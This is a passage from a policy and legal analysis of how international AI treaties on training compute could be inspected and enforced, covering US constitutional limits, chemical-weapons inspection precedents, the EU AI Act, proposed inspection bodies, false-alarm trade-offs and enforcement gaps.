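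Lower courts have sometimes been more generous. The Ninth Circuit's *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent a case about a Kansas dog kennel back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. But another court struck down a cannabis inspection scheme for giving officers too much discretion, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*. (The foundation campaigns for property rights and welcomed the ruling.)

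AI developers could argue that they resemble hotels, which the Supreme Court said were "not intrinsically dangerous" even though criminals can use them. The government could reply that frontier models pose at least as serious a risk to the public as junkyards do, but it would also have to overcome the industry's short history of regulation. Congress probably shouldn't rely on this exception, and it would lose little by requiring warrants. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his *Patel* dissent that getting warrants for Los Angeles's 2,000 or so hotels would be unworkable, but there are far fewer frontier AI companies.

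Another problem is that a device that reports continuously gives its owner no separate demand for information to challenge. Lobstermen have made a similar complaint about compulsory GPS trackers on their boats. Liberty Justice Center's brief supporting them in *Thompson v. Wilson* argues that even closely regulated businesses should have a chance to seek review before a search. Chip owners could make the same argument against location trackers.

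Customers of cloud companies have weaker protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a 1976 ruling that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records. The government could use this reasoning to obtain billing records that show who rented thousands of chips. The Supreme Court limited the rule in a 2018 case about mobile-phone location records, but it is unclear how far that limit extends.

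### How American law handles chemical inspectors

The United States already admits international inspectors to private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress set out the procedure in a 1998 statute, which had to respect the Fourth Amendment because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

Under the U.S. Code, officials must ask the owner or operator for consent, which may be withheld "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. The judge must issue it promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant has to file declarations and that the OPCW selected it properly. The OPCW randomly selects plants that make Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, giving some weight to location and to what it knows about each site. Random selection makes it harder to single out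 a company, so the judge doesn't need to see evidence of wrongdoing. The statute limits routine inspections of such plants to 20 a year across the country.

The rules are much stricter for a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation by another state. If the owner refuses consent, officials need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, so the accusing state might have to reveal intelligence to an American judge. The convention partly accommodates this by letting a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access.

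The president can also refuse an inspection of any American facility if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention gives states no such right. If Congress included the same power in a law on AI inspections, China would probably insist on a similar one, and each government could then keep inspectors out of its own most important sites.

Another section of the U.S. Code bars the government from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights over chemical inspections as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If Congress included the same rule in an AI law, the Pentagon couldn't make its cloud suppliers agree in advance to warrantless inspections.

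### Are trade secrets property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and it objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose the data. The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency might disclose it and had accepted this in return for permission to sell pesticides.

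A law could therefore reduce the risk of compensation claims by specifying in advance what AI companies will have to disclose. But in a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court limited this reasoning by holding that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, so a court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like an ordinary product or a dangerous pesticide.

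xAI raised a takings claim against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but found xAI's complaint too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. It says developers have a stronger argument for systems released before the law passed, since they had no warning.

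Reporting secrets confidentially to the government is safer for a company than publishing them. The chemical statute exempts confidential business information from public-records requests, although the government must still share it with the OPCW when the convention requires. The statute also lets a company sue the United States if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. If the company shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. Inspectors whose conduct makes the government liable face at least ten years of sanctions, which can include frozen assets.

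These remedies would be less useful to an AI developer. Money could compensate a company for a leaked chemical recipe or a leaked model, but the leaked model might also give a rival country the capability that the treaty was meant to control.

### When reporting counts as speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might apply:

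| Test | Usually applies to | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

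Courts uphold most disclosure laws under the *Zauderer* test but rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny. Until recently, they usually applied *Zauderer* when a law required a business to disclose facts. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about abortion, a subject it considered too controversial. Companies now use that decision to challenge disclosure requirements on many other subjects.

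The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since blocked two California laws on online platforms. One required social media companies to report how they dealt with subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children and to give the assessments to the state's attorney general on request. Companies did not have to publish these assessments, so keeping reports confidential may not be enough to prevent a court from blocking a reporting rule.

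On 9 November 2026 the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state may require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the court found that California probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own judgements about future climate risks. The ruling is preliminary, and the case continues.

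If courts treated AI the same way, the reporting duties safest from legal challenge would be those covering a company's own chips, electricity and training compute. A duty to assess catastrophic risk, like the one in California's SB 53, would be more vulnerable because it requires a prediction. A cloud company's reports about its customers would fall in between. They concern other people's activities, but the company can use its own records rather than estimates. The court objected to reporting suppliers' emissions partly because companies would have to rely on estimates.

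The xAI case may soon settle some of this. The trial judge treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He upheld the law for the time being but thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

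A ban on publishing model weights would also raise the question of whether publishing them is protected speech. Around 2000, in disputes over encryption exports and DVD copying, American appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects computer code. But they also recognised that code makes machines do things, which lets governments regulate it more than they can regulate books. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection as code, though people can't read weights as they can source code. Counting chips or measuring their power use would hardly raise this question.

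### Could the president act without a new law?

The reporting scheme in President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that support national defence. Critics argued that Congress meant this power for surveys of military suppliers, not for permanent supervision of a commercial industry. President Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

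*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the laws that a president might use. The most promising include the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and conditions on federal funding. But the memo says that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, is more sceptical about IEEPA. It says the act "can be dismissed fairly easily" as a basis for the president to make companies submit models for vetting.

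These views are compatible if IEEPA is useful only for a narrower task. The law deals with foreign threats, so it fits rules about foreign customers better than rules about American developers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce relied on it to propose that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but not an American company using its own chips.

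Export controls have a similar gap. They can apply inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there can count as an export. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, for instance, covered its foreign employees. But export controls give officials no general power to supervise a training run that involves only Americans, and they usually don't apply to material that anyone can download.

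A president who stretched these laws would also face less sympathetic courts. The Supreme Court expects Congress to say so clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic importance. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The president has even less power to cancel state AI laws, because Congress can override them but an executive order generally can't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 he used a four-page policy framework, described in The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026), to ask Congress to override them. Companies want one national rule so that they don't have to follow fifty state ones. But if Congress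 overrode the state laws without replacing them, California could stop receiving incident reports and quarterly risk summaries.

### The European Union's reach

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these problems because it includes powers written for this purpose. Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model if the information it obtains under Article 91 is insufficient or if a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Neither article lets the office search a company's premises, which the European Commission can do in competition cases.

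The Act requires officials to keep the trade secrets and source code they receive confidential, but it does not treat business secrecy as a general reason to refuse a request. A company can still argue that a request goes beyond what the AI Office needs, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it or restrict its model in Europe, but it can't send officials into an American data centre without American consent. The Commission's influence depends on how much the company values its European customers. A military laboratory, or a company that sells nothing in Europe, would have little to lose by refusing. The Act also excludes AI systems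 used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Joining and leaving a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must support ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but the nuclear test ban failed in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. An easier route is approval by simple majorities in both houses, which Congress used in 1972 for the first limits on long-range missiles. A president can also make a political commitment without Congress, as with the 2015 Iran agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

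Governments usually keep some military activity outside inspection. Nuclear safeguards let a state withdraw material from inspection for uses such as submarine fuel, and the United States excludes sites of direct national security significance from its agreement with the IAEA. In domestic law, Obernolte's FRONTIER Act similarly excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An exemption for military AI would leave a larger gap than one for submarine fuel, because the same chips could train a commercial model one week and a weapons model the next. One compromise would be to exempt the content of military work from inspection but still count the chips.

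Most arms treaties also let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the INF Treaty required six. In three months, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. If monitoring continued during the notice period, other countries would at least know whether such runs had begun. A treaty could also require chips supplied under it to stay under monitoring after a state left. American nuclear cooperation agreements contain similar terms for the material and equipment they cover.

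### Defining an AI chip and a training run

A treaty has to define what it covers, and definitions based on today's hardware soon go out of date. "AI chip" could mean a chip above a certain speed, but gaming processors may reach that speed within a few years. It could instead mean a chip designed for AI, but then a manufacturer could sell the same chip for another purpose.

"Training run" is no easier to define. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only the first stage would put the model below a threshold of 10^26. Obernolte's bill adds the two stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether to count compute that another model used to generate the training data. A lawyer for the developer would argue that it doesn't count, and for some models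 that could determine whether the law applied.

Very broad definitions also cause trouble, because courts may read them narrowly. American prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the chemical weapons statute for spreading irritating chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case, although its wording seemed to. Judges could respond similarly to a treaty that banned "dangerous AI research".

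Treaties often deal with technical change by putting the details in an annex that members can update more easily than the main text. In 2019, for example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its schedules. Scher and colleagues propose that a council led by the United States and China govern their AI agreement, partly because an agreement is quicker to change when few countries have to consent. Smaller members would then have to accept thresholds they had not chosen.

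American courts might not enforce the council's changes automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, were not binding law in the United States. To avoid this problem, Congress could direct an agency to turn each new threshold into an American regulation.

### Inspecting a data centre that also does government work

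Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Congress has implemented it with a law modelled on the chemical statute. A company in Virginia owns a data centre with 60,000 H100s. It uses 50,000 for commercial work and keeps 10,000 in a separate hall for the Pentagon. The treaty's inspectors ask to visit.

The president would first decide whether to refuse on national security grounds. A complete refusal would protect the Pentagon's work but would also hide the 50,000 commercial chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 57 days. The government would more likely try to negotiate a visit that left out the military hall.

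Officials would then ask the company for consent. If it refused and the inspection was routine, they would show a judge that the site was on the declared list and that the inspectors had chosen it properly. The judge would probably issue the warrant quickly. If China had requested a challenge inspection, officials would have to show probable cause. Satellite photographs of extra cooling equipment might not be enough, since the company could have installed it for a legal purpose.

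Once inside, the inspectors could count the commercial chips and examine records. But the chemical statute excludes "research data" from inspections unless the convention requires access, and a company could argue that its training logs are research data. The AI treaty would therefore need to explicitly require access to those logs.

The Pentagon's hall would remain closed, but the inspectors could calculate the largest training run it could hide. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they would need about 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 286 days for one of 10^26. If the inspectors could confirm the number of chips from purchase records or the hall's power supply, they could rule out a run above the treaty's limit that started and finished in that hall within nine months. They could not rule out a slower run there, however often they visited the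 rest of the site, or a faster one spread over several closed sites. The treaty could reduce both risks by limiting the total number of chips that each government could keep from inspection, since fewer chips would take longer to reach the limit on training runs.

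## Who would inspect, and what would follow a violation?

Someone has to employ the inspectors, read their reports and decide whether a country or company has broken the rules. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines how 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015 divided up this work. In treaties between two countries, each side almost always inspected the other. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

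The main proposals for AI differ as follows. The second row assumes that a new agency would copy the IAEA's budget and board.

| Institution | Who joins | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who decides that a breach occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator with outside auditors | Companies under one government's law | Taxpayers pay the regulator; companies usually pay the auditors | Auditors and the regulator | The regulator, subject to the courts |
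| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Ideally most countries | All member states | The agency's inspectors | A board of member states, by vote |
| Coalition led by the US and China | Those two first, then as many others as possible | Members of the executive council | A technical body and the US and Chinese governments | The executive council, by consensus |

### National regulators and an international agency

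Belfield expects national regulation to grow in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment for outside experts to review, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting. If a company refused, the government could stop it from buying large numbers of chips. California has taken an early step. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the state's law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check what they say. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, calling for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside independent assessment.

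National regulators are the quickest option to set up because they can impose fines and go to court. But a government may be lenient with its own companies, and other countries would have to take its word that it wasn't.

The international agency Belfield proposes would set common standards, monitor individual companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. He contrasts it with a proposed body that would certify each country's regulation, much as an international organisation does for civil aviation. His agency would grow out of cooperation among the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the EU, a network that did not include China.

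At the IAEA, a board of 35 states decides whether a country has complied. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Russia and China were among the three states that voted no. Inspectors supply the evidence, but board members also vote according to their alliances.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, in charge. The two countries would form an executive council, which would appoint the head of a technical body to track chips and supervise training. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. In an emergency, its head could change a compute threshold at once,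 but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, although not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested starting with a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share chips while restricting adversaries' access. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute objects that the risks he describes extend beyond the coalition's borders. Klein and Patrick (2024) doubt that any single body will emerge and expect several overlapping institutions.

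Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Any of these institutions would need evidence from these checks, but they would differ in who they allowed to see it.

Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors could leave to work for the companies they had been inspecting. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recommends drawing inspectors from countries with no frontier developers, because those countries have no companies to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia but concedes that China is unlikely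 to see an American ally as neutral.

### Following one alarm

Suppose the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is in force, and a declared Chinese data centre has 10,000 H100s that are permitted only to run finished models. Power monitors suggest that 1,000 of them have started training. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would pass the draft's monitoring threshold in seven hours and reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which it bans new training runs, in 29 days. If they were modifying an existing model, the limit would be 10^23 FLOP, which they would reach in three days.

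The United States would first ask for an explanation. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. In this example, an illegal modification could exceed the limit before the answer arrived.

China replies that engineers had installed new software, which changed how much power the chips use. That could be true. Baker and colleagues suggest several steps that inspectors could take before anyone imposed a penalty:

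1. Investigate the suspicious chips more closely, for example by checking more of their work or interviewing more staff.
2. Ask for more detailed test results than the agreement normally allows, and in the end ask to read the code.
3. Demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

At a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, switching off the 1,000 suspicious chips would cost about $48,000 a day. Switching off a million would cost about $48 million, so inspectors would need much better evidence before demanding it.

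They would also have to work out who was responsible, since the company that owns the chips may have rented them to someone else. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Inspectors could treat any that failed to report as a possible accomplice.

If the United States was still not satisfied, it could request a challenge inspection. China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the council acts only by consensus, so China could block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same if the data centre were in Virginia.

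The two powers could act quickly against a smaller country if they agreed. The council could order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Milder measures are possible too. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could limit how long AI agents work on their own and monitor how much compute a company devotes to its own use of its models. The article proposes these as general rules for a slowdown, but a council could also apply them to a single company after a minor breach.

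In the Chinese case, the United States would have to judge the evidence for itself. The draft lets a member with credible evidence take "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a modest breach could in principle justify force. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

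Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose getting around the veto by having unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. They argue that states have not used challenge inspections against countries with a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would avoid this problem, but their usefulness would depend on how often false alarms triggered them.

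### False alarms and missed breaches

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, one of which is cheating. A sensitive alarm catches 95 per cent of cheats but also goes off at 2 per cent of honest sites. A less sensitive alarm goes off at only 0.1 per cent of honest sites but catches just 60 per cent of cheats. A third option is to use the sensitive alarm and then run a second check on the sites it flags, which clears 90 per cent of the flagged honest sites but also 5 per cent of the flagged cheats.

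| Method | Honest sites accused | Chance of catching the cheat | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| Cautious alarm | 1 | 60% | 38% |
| Sensitive alarm and second check | 2 | 90% | 31% |

With the sensitive alarm alone, 19 out of 20 accusations would be false, and governments would soon stop taking them seriously. The second check removes most of the false accusations and still catches 90 per cent of cheats. This is the main reason to ask questions and investigate before passing judgement. The second check works only if its errors differ from those of the first. It would add little if new software caused errors in both.

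How cautious to be depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would presumably accept many false alarms. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller would worry more about disrupting honest companies and countries leaving the agreement after repeated false accusations.

A careful cheat could also commit many small breaches, each too ambiguous to prove. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply only some of the time. This would sometimes punish a country that had done nothing wrong.

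### Why detection is not enough

Catching a cheat deters others only if they expect a response that comes in time. In a simple model, a government gains by cheating if

(1 − pr) × G > pr × L.

Here p is the chance that inspectors detect the breach, r is the chance that other countries then respond in time to stop it, G is what the government gains if it succeeds, and L is what it loses if they respond. If p is 90 per cent but r is only 20 per cent, the loss must be more than 4.6 times the gain to deter cheating. If r is also 90 per cent, a loss of about a quarter of the gain is enough.

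Harsher penalties can partly make up for doubt about whether a violation would draw a response, but they also make countries more reluctant to join, especially if they fear false alarms. If Shulman and Armstrong were right that a successful cheater might become too powerful to punish, no penalty would make up for a late response.

The UN Security Council's record of responding to nuclear violations is discouraging. The IAEA can report a country to the council but depends on member states to act. The council first imposed sanctions on Iran 15 months after the agency's board found it in noncompliance. For North Korea, sanctions took 13 years, and by then the country had tested a nuclear bomb. The board reported Syria in 2011, but the council never passed a resolution on the Syrian reactor. In the 15 months it took to sanction Iran, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 15 AI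 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Even an agreed response to a violation can fail if major powers stop supporting it. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. When earlier UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, Russia and China said the sanctions had no legal effect. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, can each veto any Security Council resolution that would punish them.

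Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely partly on enforcement that takes effect before a breach. They compare it to income tax that an employer deducts before paying a salary. For example, a chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. No council would have to agree on a response to a violation, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres.

### Could monitoring do more harm than good?

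To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. In another version of the licensing scheme, each country would license its own chips, using a small group of licensing chips that inspectors could watch. Inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one. The country would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first group.

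They also propose keeping the monitoring devices offline, partly so that a hostile inspector could not send a command to all of them at once. They advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could misuse them.

These safeguards protect countries and companies from foreign inspectors but do less to protect people from their own governments. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian rulers could misuse a system that centralises chips and keeps track of researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse. That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence may come fairly soon. People who doubt it would see the surveillance as harmful and of little benefit.

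Officials can also abuse vague powers without a treaty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Published rules and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder.

Inspectors could also leak a developer's secrets. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could remember an algorithm they had seen. The confidential methods that Baker and colleagues favour would reveal much less, but most are not ready.

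Monitoring could also strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. Some of them are asking for regulation. Besides Microsoft's proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a plan for a federal framework. Belfield replies that a high compute threshold exempts small developers, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does. His argument is sound for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not for one of 10^22, which a university could reach with three H100s in 100 days.

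Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies build it. They argue that this protects developers from burdensome licensing, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says rules on use can be just as onerous, and often more so.

The burden on open research depends mostly on what the rules forbid. Reporting large training runs would hardly affect a scientist who publishes a new algorithm. But Scher and colleagues would ban members from funding, teaching or publishing research that leads towards superintelligence. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. These objections are stronger against a halt to AI progress than against monitoring alone.

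Finally, a successful inspection may reassure people too much. Baker and colleagues stress that confirming a model stayed below a compute limit does not show that the limit was low enough to keep people safe. Inspectors should therefore state exactly which rule they checked and avoid calling a site or a model "safe".

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have no agreement to limit or inspect AI training. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. But the next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the proposed members of a new UN scientific panel on AI by a large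 majority, with the United States voting against them.

China has been more welcoming to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that November. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. Supporting the organisation does not commit China to admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

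The two governments talk to each other about AI and discussed distillation in July 2026. The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss AI and international security, and Sam Altman spoke there.

Six days later, the White House announced its voluntary accord with American companies. The main argument for such an accord over a treaty is that it can start at once. It needs no Senate vote, no Chinese consent and no foreign inspectors, and the companies can develop auditing methods that a later treaty might use. But it does not bind any Chinese company. The Lowy Institute argues that a slowdown would need an international agreement.

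History gives some reason for pessimism about such an agreement. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. As an alternative, it considers an international monopoly, in which a single body would develop the most advanced AI. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

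Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. They suggested starting with sharing information and other confidence-building measures, then adding limits as political support grew. Other countries could prepare in the meantime. The Lowy Institute wants Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, to test power monitoring and other verification methods in working facilities.
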